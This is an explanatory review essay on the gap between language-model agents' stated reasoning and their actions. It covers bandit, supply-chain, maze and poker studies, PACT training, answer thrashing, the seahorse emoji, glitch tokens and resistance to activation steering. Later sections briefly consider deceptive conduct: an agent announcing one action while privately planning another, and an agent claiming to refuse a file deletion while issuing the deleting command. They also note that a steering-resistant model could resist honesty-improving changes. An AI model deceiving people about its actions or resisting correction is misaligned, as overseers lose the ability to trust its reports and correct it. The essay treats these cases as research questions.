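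In an example response that Schmied and colleagues print, the model had pressed only green and blue, and it correctly gave all the other buttons an infinite score. It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green, explaining that the others were a high priority but green deserved another try. The error came before the action, when the model drew a conclusion that contradicted its own figures. The button it pressed matched that conclusion. One response can't show how often this happened, but Schmied and colleagues compared the button pressed with the model's figures rather than with its conclusion, so the 58% may include many such cases.

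The model's main difficulty seems to have been exploring. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. The reward depended on what the chosen button returned, and the training adjusted both the reasoning and the choice. Both models lost less reward afterwards. The smaller one also tried more buttons and became less likely to copy whichever button appeared most often in its history, though it still did so when that button had been repeated many times. Adding a bonus of 1 point for each untried button raised the share of buttons it tried from about 50% to 70%. The researchers conclude that the training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but they had measured that gap only in the 27-billion-weight model and don't report measuring it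 after fine-tuning, so the better choices could have come from better reasoning without a narrower gap.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations of UCB worked very well even when the demonstrations left out the written calculations, so a model can learn to take the right action without writing out the reasoning behind it.

### Diagnosing a problem and responding badly

In the bandit experiment, a formula gives the right button. In most longer tasks, judging which action was right requires working out what the agent could have known. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) presents a test designed to deal with this problem. A language model manages purchasing for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. The importer's costs depend on six hidden conditions, including demand, congestion at the port and whether a canal is open, but the model sees only symptoms, such as how long ships are waiting.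 Every week it decides how much to order and explains why in writing. At normal freight rates, shipping a unit by sea costs $4 or $6, depending on the route, and takes three weeks or more. Flying one in costs $15, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

Comparing the model with a purchaser who could see the hidden conditions would be unfair. In the first week of a real canal closure, the traffic figures look exactly as they do in a false alarm. A purchaser who knew whether the closure was real would prepare only for a real one. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would do worse, and this would look like a failure to act on what it knew, even though it never knew whether the closure was real.

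Deb and Krishnan's reference policy therefore sees only the figures that the model sees. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest of a small set of actions. A second, much simpler policy ignores the symptoms and orders up to a fixed stock level every week. The model's score compares its cost with both:

skill = (cost of the simple policy − model's cost) / (cost of the simple policy − cost of the reference policy)

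In one scenario, the simple policy cost $9,101, the reference policy cost $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, which gives a score of 0.26. A negative score means the model would have spent less by ignoring every symptom.

Deb and Krishnan ran four models through 50 scenarios each, finishing in July 2026. GPT-5 mini read the weekly explanations and listed the problems mentioned in them. The last two columns of the table give the share of weeks with a real problem in which the importer ran out of stock.

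| Model | Problems noticed | Average skill | Ran out, problem named | Ran out, problem not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

All four models noticed most problems, usually in the week they began. The two with negative scores were slightly quicker than the others, so slow diagnosis can't explain their high costs.

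The models sometimes overreacted and sometimes did too little. During a two-week canal closure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro locked in freight prices for four weeks, flew in units and ordered 80 more when it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week. GPT-5.4 did too little in some respects. In 87% of the scenarios where freight prices spiked, it never locked them in, although it mentioned the spikes in its explanations.

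Deb and Krishnan define the "knowing-doing rate" as the share of correctly diagnosed weeks that end without enough stock. They warn against using it to rank the models, because a shortage may result from an order placed weeks earlier. As the last two columns show, the importer ran out of stock more often when the model had named the problem, presumably because severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause a shortage.

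An agent can also identify the problem without identifying the right action. In the scenario where Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.26, it correctly identified congestion at the port, then stopped ordering by sea when it had no stock left. It explained that 104 units were already on their way, but those units were stuck behind the congestion. Its decision followed from its reasoning, but it was wrong about when the units would arrive.

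The reference policy also has the true probabilities that govern each hidden condition, such as how likely congestion is to last another week, while the models get only a description in words. Part of a low score could therefore come from a poor estimate of how long a problem would last.

### Separating missing information from a bad choice

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical way to divide these causes. Suppose the household robot puts a probability of 0.7 on the cup being in the kitchen and 0.3 on the bedroom, and choosing the right room is worth 10 points. Going to the kitchen is worth 7 points on average, and going to the bedroom 3. If the robot knew where the cup was, it could always get 10.

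If it goes to the bedroom, its *expected regret* is 10 − 3 = 7 points. Of these, 4 are the difference between the bedroom and the kitchen, which was the best choice given what it believed. This is the *belief-action gap*. The other 3 are the *value of perfect state information*, or how much it would gain on average from finding out where the cup is before choosing. In general:

expected regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect state information

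If a robot goes to the kitchen because it believes a cup is there, its belief-action gap is 0, even if the cup turns out to be in the bedroom.

Okcu and colleagues applied this to gpt-oss-20b, the model that Arghal's team had tested, in a similar text maze with a key and a locked door. They had to estimate both the model's beliefs and its values. For its beliefs, they trained probes to read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. For its values, they used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for the values that would best explain an agent's choices. If an agent often moves from square A to square B when it could have gone to square C, it presumably values B more than C.

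They analysed 3,194 decisions, comparing the move the model made after reasoning with the one it gave when forced to answer immediately.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning reduced the belief-action gap by over 40%, but the value of perfect information rose, so total regret fell much less. The probes also became less accurate. They identified the model's exact square 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterward. The model's moves became more consistent with the decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs became vaguer. The model itself may have been no less certain of its position, since that information could have moved to activations that the probes didn't cover.

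The estimated values are a more serious weakness. On situations held back from the fitting, they predicted only 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four moves. If the values are wrong, a model that acts perfectly on its real preferences will still appear to have a belief-action gap. Before reasoning, the values predicted only 29.2% of moves, and the gap was larger. Part of the apparent improvement could therefore come from a better fit rather than more consistent behaviour. The two sets of values were also fitted separately, so a point of regret may not mean quite the same in each column.

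In another experiment, Okcu and colleagues kept the model's activations but fitted the values to the best possible moves instead of the moves it made. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations evidently contained enough information to work out good moves, which the model often didn't make. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the model could have used the information. The researchers also found three decisions in which the model walked into a wall that it correctly reported when asked about it separately. Asking may have prompted the model to work out something it hadn't considered when it chose its move.

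### When the model settles on a move

To see how a decision forms, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made it choose a move immediately. They considered the model committed once its preferred move stopped changing. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. Before that, the model changed its preferred move six times on average.

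When the model changed its preferred move, it was rarely because it had corrected a mistake about the maze. The researchers asked it six factual questions, such as whether it had the key, before and after each of 682 such changes. Any of its answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 cases.

The reasoning text influenced the model's choice, even though half of it typically came after the choice had settled. To test this, the researchers took part of the reasoning from one decision and placed it after the description of a different one. On average, the model gave a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that belonged to the transplanted reasoning, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made in that position. The transplanted text outweighed the map the model was given.

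When Okcu and colleagues added a one-sentence claim that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had been less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and still switched 62.5% of the time if it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

Changing activations had much less effect. The researchers found a point near the end of the reasoning where a program could estimate from the activations how firmly the model had decided. Pushing the activations there towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activations at the last 12 reasoning tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. Other edits might work better, since Arghal's team had changed the model's moves by replacing activations in every layer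 at once.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants an agent's actions to depend on its written reasoning, but they also show that an agent can follow that reasoning whether or not it is correct. Following its notes perfectly would not make the household robot more useful if someone had swapped them for notes about another house.

### Where the reasoning fails in poker

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, divided the path from reasoning to action into two steps, from the agent's reasoning to its stated conclusion and from that conclusion to its action. The agents were language models playing Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players share some of the cards. A player's *equity* is the share of the pot that the hand wins on average. The *pot odds* are the amount a player must pay to stay in, divided by the size of the pot after that payment. If a player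 must pay 20 chips to stay in and the pot will then hold 120, the pot odds are 0.167, and staying in gains chips on average if equity is higher than that.

Wang compared what each agent said it would do with what it did. When the agent had to state its decision on a separate, labelled line, the two differed only 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The DeepSeek figure covers only the 62% of responses that included this line. A simpler method looked for the last phrase such as "should raise" anywhere in the reasoning, and gave mismatch rates of 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. Most of the difference between the two methods came from the simpler one misreading the agent's decision. An agent that considers calling before it decides to raise mentions both, and the simpler method may pick the wrong one.

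An earlier study, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), also reported a knowing-doing gap in poker. GPT-4.1-mini scored how consistent each action was with the reasoning, from 0 to 2. A single score can't show which of the two steps went wrong.

To examine the first step, Wang had Haiku write its equity, the pot odds, the rule it was using and its decision on separate lines. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. Haiku disagreed with the reference answer in 38% of the decisions that Wang could read. These errors had three causes of similar size:

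- In 38% of them, Haiku's estimate of its equity was too far off.
- In 33%, its figures were reasonable and its rule was correct, but its decision didn't follow from them.
- The remaining 29% were close calls.

In one case, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 against pot odds of 0.167 and restated the rule, which required it to raise. It then decided to call, because it rated the hand as only marginally strong against several opponents. Of the 218 decisions like this, 99.5% were more cautious than the rule allowed. If Haiku had been unable to compare two numbers, it should have made mistakes in both directions.

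Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically reduced these mistakes from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They made up only 8% of the DeepSeek-Reasoner errors that Wang could classify, so Haiku's pattern doesn't apply to every model.

Wang compared Haiku's decision with Haiku's own figures and stated rule, and they are inconsistent even if the rule is poor. Wang acknowledges that the rule is a crude guide to poker, and hesitating to raise against several opponents may sometimes be sensible.

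### Was the intention overridden?

One explanation for these gaps is that the agent forms the right intention but a stronger tendency overrides it. Haiku's mistakes fit this description fairly well. Its caution pushed its choices in one direction, and a direct instruction to ignore that caution only halved the mistakes. Gemma's preference for familiar buttons is similar.

Nothing can override an intention that an agent never formed, and reciting a rule because the prompt asks for it doesn't necessarily mean the agent has decided to follow it. When Haiku called instead of raising, its stated decision was also to call, so its caution seems to have affected which intention it formed rather than overriding an intention to raise. A clearer case of an overridden intention would be answer thrashing, where a model firmly states one conclusion and immediately writes another that it has just rejected.

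### Was the stated reasoning the real cause?

Another possibility is that the reasoning never controlled the action. Mishra's team trained models on questions whose correct answer was always option A, and many of them chose A whatever answer their reasoning supported.

The transplanted reasoning rules out the strong version of this explanation for gpt-oss-20b, but a weaker version is plausible. In the decisions where the model eventually moved right, it already gave that move an average probability of 0.66 before any reasoning. In such cases the text may mostly have confirmed an existing preference, and much of the text after that preference settled may have made no difference.

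Neither the bandit study nor the poker study edited the reasoning to test whether it caused the action. In poker, an experimenter could change Haiku's written equity from 0.42 to 0.10 and see whether Haiku folded. If Haiku still called, the number probably didn't determine its decision.

Some evidence from inside the models suggests that recognizing the right action is partly disconnected from taking it. Deb and Krishnan describe another group's study in which probes could detect both whether a model registered that it needed a tool and whether it would call one. The two signals became less aligned in the later layers.

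An agent could similarly tell its user that it won't delete some files, and still issue the command that deletes them. This could happen because training that rewards written refusals directly makes those refusals more likely, but makes harmful tool calls less likely only if the model generalises from one kind of output to the other. A safety test that checks only the reply would record a refusal, so testers also need to check the tool calls.

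### Was the deviation planned?

An agent might also say one thing and do another on purpose. Its action then follows its intention, and only its announcement is false. Suppose two household robots share one charging dock. One writes in its private notes that it will stay on the dock until morning, tells the other that it will leave at midnight, and then stays. Someone who compared only the announcement with the action could not tell whether the robot had lied or had meant to leave and failed.

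An agent that announces one action and takes another may have planned to do so, or it may have failed to act on its intention. Telling these cases apart requires records of what the agent privately intended, what it announced and what it did. If the private intention matches the action but not the announcement, the agent planned the deviation. If the private intention matches the announcement instead, something went wrong between intention and action.

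Repeating the situation is another way to test whether a robot breaks its word deliberately or fails to carry out its intentions. If the robots share the dock every night, each has a reason to keep its word, because the other can retaliate the next night. That reason is absent on the last night. A robot that breaks its word deliberately should therefore do so more often that night, provided it knows the night is the last, while one that fails to carry out its intentions should fail about as often on any night.

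However, private notes are imperfect evidence. A model may have learned that people read them, or the plan it writes there may be false for the same reasons as any other reasoning it states.

None of the experiments in this section gave the agent much reason to mislead anyone. The bandit and the maze had no other players. The purchasing models explained themselves in a compulsory field that no competitor read. The poker players had opponents, but the shared game state contained cards, chips and bets, not the players' reasoning. Haiku also gave its reason for calling, which would be odd if it were trying to hide a plan. Planned deviation is therefore an unlikely explanation for these gaps. Haiku's 0.7% mismatch rate is also weak evidence of whether it would do what it told an opponent it would do, because its reasoning wasn't shared with opponents.

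### Training an agent to carry out its own plan

Ordinary reinforcement learning can penalize a correct plan when only the action was wrong, because it applies a below-average reward to the whole response. For example, if a phone agent correctly writes that it should tap the plus button but then issues a command to open an app, the update can make the correct sentence less probable along with the wrong command.

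Rewarding the agent whenever its action matches its plan would not solve this, because the agent could earn the reward by writing a plan to open the app, which would still be the wrong action.

*PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that corrects the agent's action and leaves its plan alone. Each training example includes the correct action. A program finds responses in which the plan matches the correct action but the action taken does not, and adjusts the training accordingly.

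It protects the plan by replacing any negative update to the plan's tokens with zero:

update signal for plan tokens = max(*A*, 0)

*A* is the response's *advantage*, which is positive if its reward is above the average for several responses to the same prompt and negative if it is below. The other tokens keep the original value, so the wrong command still becomes less likely.

The program also builds a corrected copy of the response, which keeps the reasoning but replaces the wrong action with the right one. An additional training term raises the probability of the right action relative to the wrong one. Because the reasoning is identical in both copies, the model has to learn to choose a different action after it.

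Cai and colleagues compared four versions of a model with 9 billion weights. AndroidWorld and OSWorld are sets of tasks on simulated phones and computers. The last column shows how often the model's checkable actions matched its stated plan in AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone sessions.

| Training | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | Plan matched action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 60.3% | 40.9% | 83.7% |
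| Repairs any wrong action | 61.2% | 41.2% | 80.0% |
| Repairs only where the plan was right | 62.9% | 42.6% | 86.4% |
| PACT (also protects the plan) | 69.0% | 44.2% | 89.7% |

Repairing every wrong action made the model's plans and actions match less often. It also taught the model to take the right action after a wrong plan, which would explain the drop. Protecting correct plans accounted for most of PACT's improvement on the phone tasks.

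A smaller test isolated the step from plan to action. Cai and colleagues collected 23 situations in which the ordinary model had written a valid plan and then wrongly tried to open an app. They gave each version of the model the same written plan and had it continue from there. The ordinary model chose the right action in 13 cases, and PACT did in all 23. So a correct plan in context was not always enough for the ordinary model, and training fixed this in the cases tested.

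The overall gains are less certain. AndroidWorld has only 116 tasks, so the improvement of 8.6 percentage points means ten more completed tasks, some of which could be due to chance. The gain on OSWorld was 12 tasks out of 369.

In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem by training literature-search agents to draft a plan before acting. The agents needed fewer steps without becoming less accurate, but that alone doesn't show that they followed their plans more closely. PACT's evaluation directly measures how closely an agent follows its plan. Its training method, however, needs a plan specific enough for a program to check and a recorded correct action to check it against. If the phone agent plans a different but equally good way to reach the same screen, PACT will not count the plan as correct, and a failed attempt to carry it out gets only the ordinary training.

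## When a language model writes what it has just rejected

A language model sometimes writes an answer, states that it is wrong, and then writes it again. The rejection and the repeated answer can be only a few words apart. In most of the poker errors, by contrast, the model's action matched its stated decision, and the mistake came earlier in its reasoning. Several faults can produce this repetition, and they arise at different points between the model's internal state and the text it writes.

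### From internal state to written token

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the *internal state*. After the last layer, the *output layer* compares this state with a list of numbers that it stores for every token in the vocabulary. In gpt-oss-120b, there are 201,088 tokens with 2,880 numbers each, according to Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*. The comparison gives each token a score:

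score(*v*) = *h* · *w*ᵥ

Here *h* is the internal state, *w*ᵥ is the stored list for token *v*, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A formula called *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(*v*) = exp(score(*v*) / *T*) / Σ exp(score(*u*) / *T*), summed over all tokens *u*

*T* is the *temperature*, which the developer or user sets. A sampling program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text.

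Suppose the household robot's camera shows the cup on the left, and its written plan has reached "the cup is on the". The token "left" scores 4 points higher than "right", and no other token has a realistic chance. At temperature *T*, the probability of writing "right" is then 1 / (1 + exp(4 / *T*)). This is 1.8% at a temperature of 1 and 0.03% at 0.5, where the lead is effectively doubled. Over 50 such choices, the chance of writing "right" at least once is about 60% at a temperature of 1 and 1.7% at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the program takes the token with the highest score.

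Such a slip can happen even when the network works correctly, just as the mouse on the ice can choose the right direction and still slide the other way. But the wrong token then becomes part of the text that the model reads before choosing its next token. The model can't delete it and can only write a correction after it. If the wrong token is in a tool call, the software may run the command before the model can correct it.

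A sampling slip is also unlikely to recur. If "right" has a 1.8% chance each time, the chance that the robot writes it five times in a row is about 1 in 530 million. So when a model keeps writing something it has rejected, the network itself is probably giving the rejected token a high score.

### Answer thrashing in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case from training. The model was working out the area of a triangle and reached the equation −½*S* = −12, which gives *S* = 24, but it wrote 48. It then checked the calculation, got 24, and still gave 48 cm² as its final answer.

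The model noticed the mismatch and wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", but repeated the error. It apologised, gave 48 again, and corrected this to 24 in capital letters. At one point it proposed accepting 48 and moving on, and suggested that a demon had possessed it. Eventually it said it would type 48 in its response because its fingers were clearly possessed. In the response, it multiplied both sides by −2 and correctly obtained 24, but put 48 in the box for the final answer.

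Anthropic calls this *answer thrashing* and had also seen it in the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. It often occurred on problems where the answer stored in the training program was wrong. In this case, the program rewarded the model more for answering 48, although the correct answer was 24.

The policy-gradient update reinforces a whole response. If the label is wrong and the model is rewarded for correctly deriving 24 but then answering 48, the update strengthens both the correct derivation and the wrong answer. Training on a wrong label can therefore leave the model's arithmetic intact while making it more likely to answer 48 to this problem.

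Anthropic looked for that tendency using an *attribution graph*, a diagram that estimates which internal *features* (patterns of activations that often correspond to recognisable concepts) contributed to an output. The graph traced the answer 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. Anthropic also used an *activation oracle*, a tool that describes activations in words. Its output for one token of the problem statement included the claim that the standard answer was 48.

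Both results support the explanation that the model had memorised a wrong answer, though they come from a single transcript. An activation oracle's descriptions can also be wrong, since it generates them as text. A stronger test would be to switch off the "say 48" feature and see whether the model then put 24 in the box.

A feature representing panic and anxiety was also active during thrashing, as was one representing admissions of having misspoken or mistyped. A third, related to frustration, was active in some cases. Their activity doesn't establish what causes the behaviour. The frustration feature was also active when the model was stuck on an integral and kept arriving at *I* = *I*, and the panic feature was active in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress. Anthropic's estimate that the panic feature was genuinely active in about 0.5% of reinforcement-learning episodes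 is therefore not an estimate of how often answer thrashing occurs.

When Anthropic interviewed Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, one instance described thrashing as "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it". This description fits the transcript, but it is weak evidence of how thrashing works. Some of the interviewed instances had read drafts of the system card, and the model has also learned from a great deal of human writing about people who can't stop themselves. The model has no fingers, so it presumably borrowed the remark about possessed fingers from such writing.

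Anthropic did not observe distressed behaviour of this kind in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to occur much outside training. Most users' questions were never paired with a wrong answer in training, so no memorised answer would compete with the calculation. A user might still encounter the problem by asking a question very similar to one that was mislabelled.

### An emoji that does not exist

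A model may also reject what it writes because the output it is trying to produce doesn't exist. Unicode, the standard that defines which characters computers can display, has never included a seahorse emoji. In 2025, people noticed that asking ChatGPT for one could start a long series of wrong emoji and corrections. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports a response from GPT-5 that switched between claiming to have found the emoji and denying it.

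Theia Vogel, an AI researcher, investigated the loop in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) using the *logit lens*. *interpreting GPT* introduced this method, which applies the output layer to the internal state at earlier layers to show which tokens the model would favour if it had to answer at that point. According to *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026), Vogel found that the late layers build up something like "seahorse" combined with "emoji". That is a sensible way to prepare to write the emoji, and it would work for a fish or a horse. But no token or sequence of tokens produces a seahorse emoji, so the output layer gives the highest score to a similar emoji, such as a tropical fish.

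The model can recognise the mistake only after it has written the fish. It then writes that this is the wrong emoji and tries again. Because the request hasn't changed, the model forms much the same internal state and writes another wrong emoji. Spicker describes responses that run through a series of marine animals before settling into a cycle or giving up. The household robot would behave similarly if its owner asked for a blue cup in a house that had none. It might pick up a blue bowl, see through its camera that this was not a cup, put it back, and reach for a blue jug.

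Spicker concludes that the model's knowledge is correct and only its output channel is inadequate, so more factual training would not help. This seems wrong for the seahorse emoji. The model behaves as though the emoji exists, which is a factual error, and a model without that error could reply that there is no such emoji. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two explanations that Vogel offers for the false belief. The belief may be common in the training text, or models and people may both infer it from the many other sea creatures that have emoji. Someone formally proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal was rejected in 2018.

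Other models answered correctly, which also counts against Spicker's conclusion. heise online found that Gemini and Meta AI knew there was no seahorse emoji, and even knew about the blog post on the phenomenon. In an informal test published by the AI company Opper, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all said the emoji didn't exist. Mistral Large said it did, and offered a shark, an octopus and a blowfish while saying that each was incorrect. The test was a single run, and the prompt included the question of whether the emoji existed before the request to see it, which may have made the right answer easier to reach. Still, these models presumably could no more output a seahorse than GPT-5 could, and they avoided the loop because they had the fact right.

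Futurism's *In Its Confusion* links ChatGPT's behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency to give users an answer they will like. That could explain why the model first says yes, but sycophancy alone would give it little reason to say that its own fish emoji was wrong. Vogel's account explains both the wrong emoji and the corrections.

### Tokens that a model cannot repeat

With *anomalous tokens*, also called glitch tokens, the required output exists, but the model can't use it properly. People usually find these tokens by asking a model to repeat a string. The model may receive the whole string as one token, so it doesn't see the individual letters that a person would copy. If it has learned little about that token, it may reply with something unrelated.

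*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a 2023 forum post whose title contains one of these tokens, made the problem widely known. The usual explanation is that developers build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A username that appears thousands of times in the first collection may get its own token but hardly appear in the second. Training therefore seldom changes the numbers that represent the token, and they stay close to their random starting values.

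Newer models have had the same problem. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes a search through the roughly 128,000 tokens of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The test told the model to repeat a string and nothing else. When the string was " Nameeee", with a space at the front, the models sometimes treated it as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

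Researchers can now find some of these tokens without prompting the model. Miyashita analysed the output layer of gpt-oss-120b using *singular value decomposition*, which splits a table of numbers into directions and measures the strength of each. A score based on these directions picked out a Chinese token that users had already reported as anomalous. Finding one known case shows that the method can work, but not how many such tokens it would miss or how many ordinary ones it would wrongly flag.

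Miyashita also compared the output layers of two small models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The layer barely changed in Gemma-2-2B but changed substantially in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Later training can therefore leave an output layer almost unchanged, so a fault from the first stage of training may survive in a finished assistant.

An anomalous token can cause errors when a model reads it or when it writes it. Many models store one list of numbers for reading a token and another for writing it, although GPT-2 uses the same list for both. If the numbers for reading are poor, the model never identifies the string it should repeat. It may intend to write an emoji instead, and do so correctly. If only the numbers for writing are poor, the model may identify the string but be unable to give its token a high enough score. An experimenter could separate these cases by supplying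 the same string in smaller pieces, so that the model reads familiar tokens. If it still couldn't write the whole token, the fault would probably be in the output. The DeepSeek models' varied misreadings of " Nameeee" look more like a fault in reading.

A model can also read a strange input correctly and still lose control of its output. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a response in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct recognised that its prompt looked like encoded text and began to list the unusual characters. It then repeated one Korean syllable for thousands of tokens, followed by a lion emoji until it reached the maximum length. Unlike Claude or GPT-5, it never objected to what it was writing. Each repetition probably made the next one more likely, much as earlier wrong sums led to further wrong sums in Sinha's experiments.

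### Correcting a mistake while its cause remains

Anthropic found answer thrashing while reviewing its training data, where it could not vary the strength of the conflict. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, created a similar conflict on purpose. They used *activation steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal state at every token to push its text towards a subject. They asked models to explain 38 ordinary things, such as how to organise a closet, while adding a pattern unrelated to the question.

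In one example, researchers boosted a feature for body positions in Llama-3.3-70B and asked it how to calculate probability. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake, and explained probability. A second language model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The feature was still boosted during the second attempt, and that answer included an irrelevant mention of Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

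Such recoveries were uncommon. Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and the new attempt was better in about half of those, or 3.8% of the total. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, recovered in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. The judge counted only explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", so the figures exclude responses that returned to the subject without comment. The results don't show whether the larger model did better because of its size, design or training.

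Recovery was most common when steering was strong enough to take the model off the subject but weak enough to leave its text coherent. Stronger steering made the text repetitive and recovery less likely.

#### What triggers the correction

A model might restart because it detects the disturbance in its activations, or because it detects that the text it has written is off-topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving the beginning of a steered response to the same model with steering switched off. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. It had no disturbance to detect, so reading the off-topic text was enough to trigger a restart.

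Steering also made the corrections less effective. Restarts succeeded about 95% of the time in the unsteered model and about 50% of the time in the steered model. This resembles the triangle problem, in which Claude repeatedly recognised that 48 was wrong but could not correct it for long while the tendency to write 48 remained.

The researchers then examined how the model stayed on the subject after a correction. One possibility is that it simply continued the relevant text it had just written. They compared three kinds of steered text from 447 episodes, using a separate relevance score:

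| Steered text | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| Written with no earlier text to continue | 8.7 |
| Continuing a relevant passage from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| Written by the model after its own correction | 54.5 |

A relevant passage helped, but accounted for only about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger cue than ordinary relevant text, or from internal mechanisms that the correction activates. Selection may also contribute. If the 447 episodes were ones in which the second attempt beat the first, which is how the paper defines resistance, then the last row contains only successes, while the other two rows were not filtered by success.

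Some evidence points to internal mechanisms for self-correction. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched their questions and shuffled answers that didn't. When they set these features to zero, restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses. Switching off other features that were similarly active did not reduce successful recoveries. The 26 features therefore contribute to self-correction, although most restarts still happened without them. About half were more active in relevant text and half in irrelevant text, so as a group they don't simply detect when the model goes off topic.

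#### Teaching a model to correct itself

Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7% when it was given a one-sentence instruction to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. Successful recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8% because the model restarted more often, not because each attempt was more likely to succeed. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on examples of self-correction. It also restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

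These results show that writing "wait, that's not right" and getting the answer right are partly separate skills. A model can learn the phrase from examples and still fail to correct its answer, just as Claude wrote in capital letters that 48 was wrong and then wrote 48 again. However, the fine-tuning result comes from one small model and one training method, and the examples did not include active steering. Training a model while it is being steered toward errors might teach it to resist.

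More resistance to steering isn't always desirable. Developers may steer a model to make it more honest or less harmful, and a model that resists steering could resist these changes too. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model cannot distinguish helpful steering from an attack.

### Failed control or competing processes

Claude's triangle answer can be read as a failure of control, in which the model had decided on 24 but something prevented it from writing that. Alternatively, training may have produced two processes, one that calculates an answer and one that recalls an answer from the wording of the problem. Neither would need to control the other. Both would affect the scores in the output layer, and sometimes the recalled answer would score higher.

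An example with invented numbers shows how competition could produce the oscillation. Suppose the calculation adds 6 to the score of "24" and the memory adds 5 to the score of "48". At a temperature of 1, the model writes "48" about 27% of the time. If the 48s already in the text add another 2 to that token's score, it leads by 1 and the model writes it about 73% of the time. Working through the equation again could raise the score of "24" enough to put it back ahead. The model would then alternate between the two answers even though no controller had failed.

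The main evidence for failed control is the model's protests, which consistently treated 24 as right and 48 as an accident. By contrast, many of Mishra's models worked out the right number and chose option A without any sign of conflict. But a model can produce such protests by comparing the text so far with the calculation, as the unsteered Llama did when it was given someone else's off-topic opening. Whether models can tell intended from unintended outputs by any other means is a separate experimental question.

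Claude's last answer also fits the control reading poorly. Shortly before giving it, the model wrote that it would answer 48, so the number in the box matched its latest stated plan. Whether the model did what it intended depends on whether that plan or the calculation expressed its intention. It may not have had a settled intention, since it changed its stated decision every few lines.

A follow-up calculation would help distinguish the two readings. Suppose the experimenter adds that the triangle's base is 8 cm and asks for its height, which is 6 cm if the area is 24 and 12 cm if it is 48. If the model wrote 48 for the area but reliably used 24 in everything that followed, it would have one settled answer and the fault would lie close to the output. If it sometimes used 48, the two answers would be competing deeper in the network. Switching off the "say 48" feature would not distinguish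 the readings, because both predict that the model would then answer 24.

Another experiment could test whether a controller normally holds back the memorised answer, 48. Researchers could find features that are active when the model rejects 48, then switch them off before it writes any answer. If those features are part of a controller, 48 should immediately become more common. If they only help the model comment on what it has written, the first answer should stay much the same and only the rejections should decrease. McKenzie's results are closer to the second outcome, since switching off the 26 features reduced restarts but barely changed the quality of first attempts. However, the models in that study were not holding back a memorised answer.

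Another useful test would be to take a version of Claude saved before it trained on the wrong label and give it the triangle transcript, cut off just before the final answer. If that version finished with 24, the cause would be the memorised answer, not the confused text. If it also wrote 48, the repetitions in the text would be enough to produce the error, and a model never trained on the wrong label could make it after taking over the conversation.

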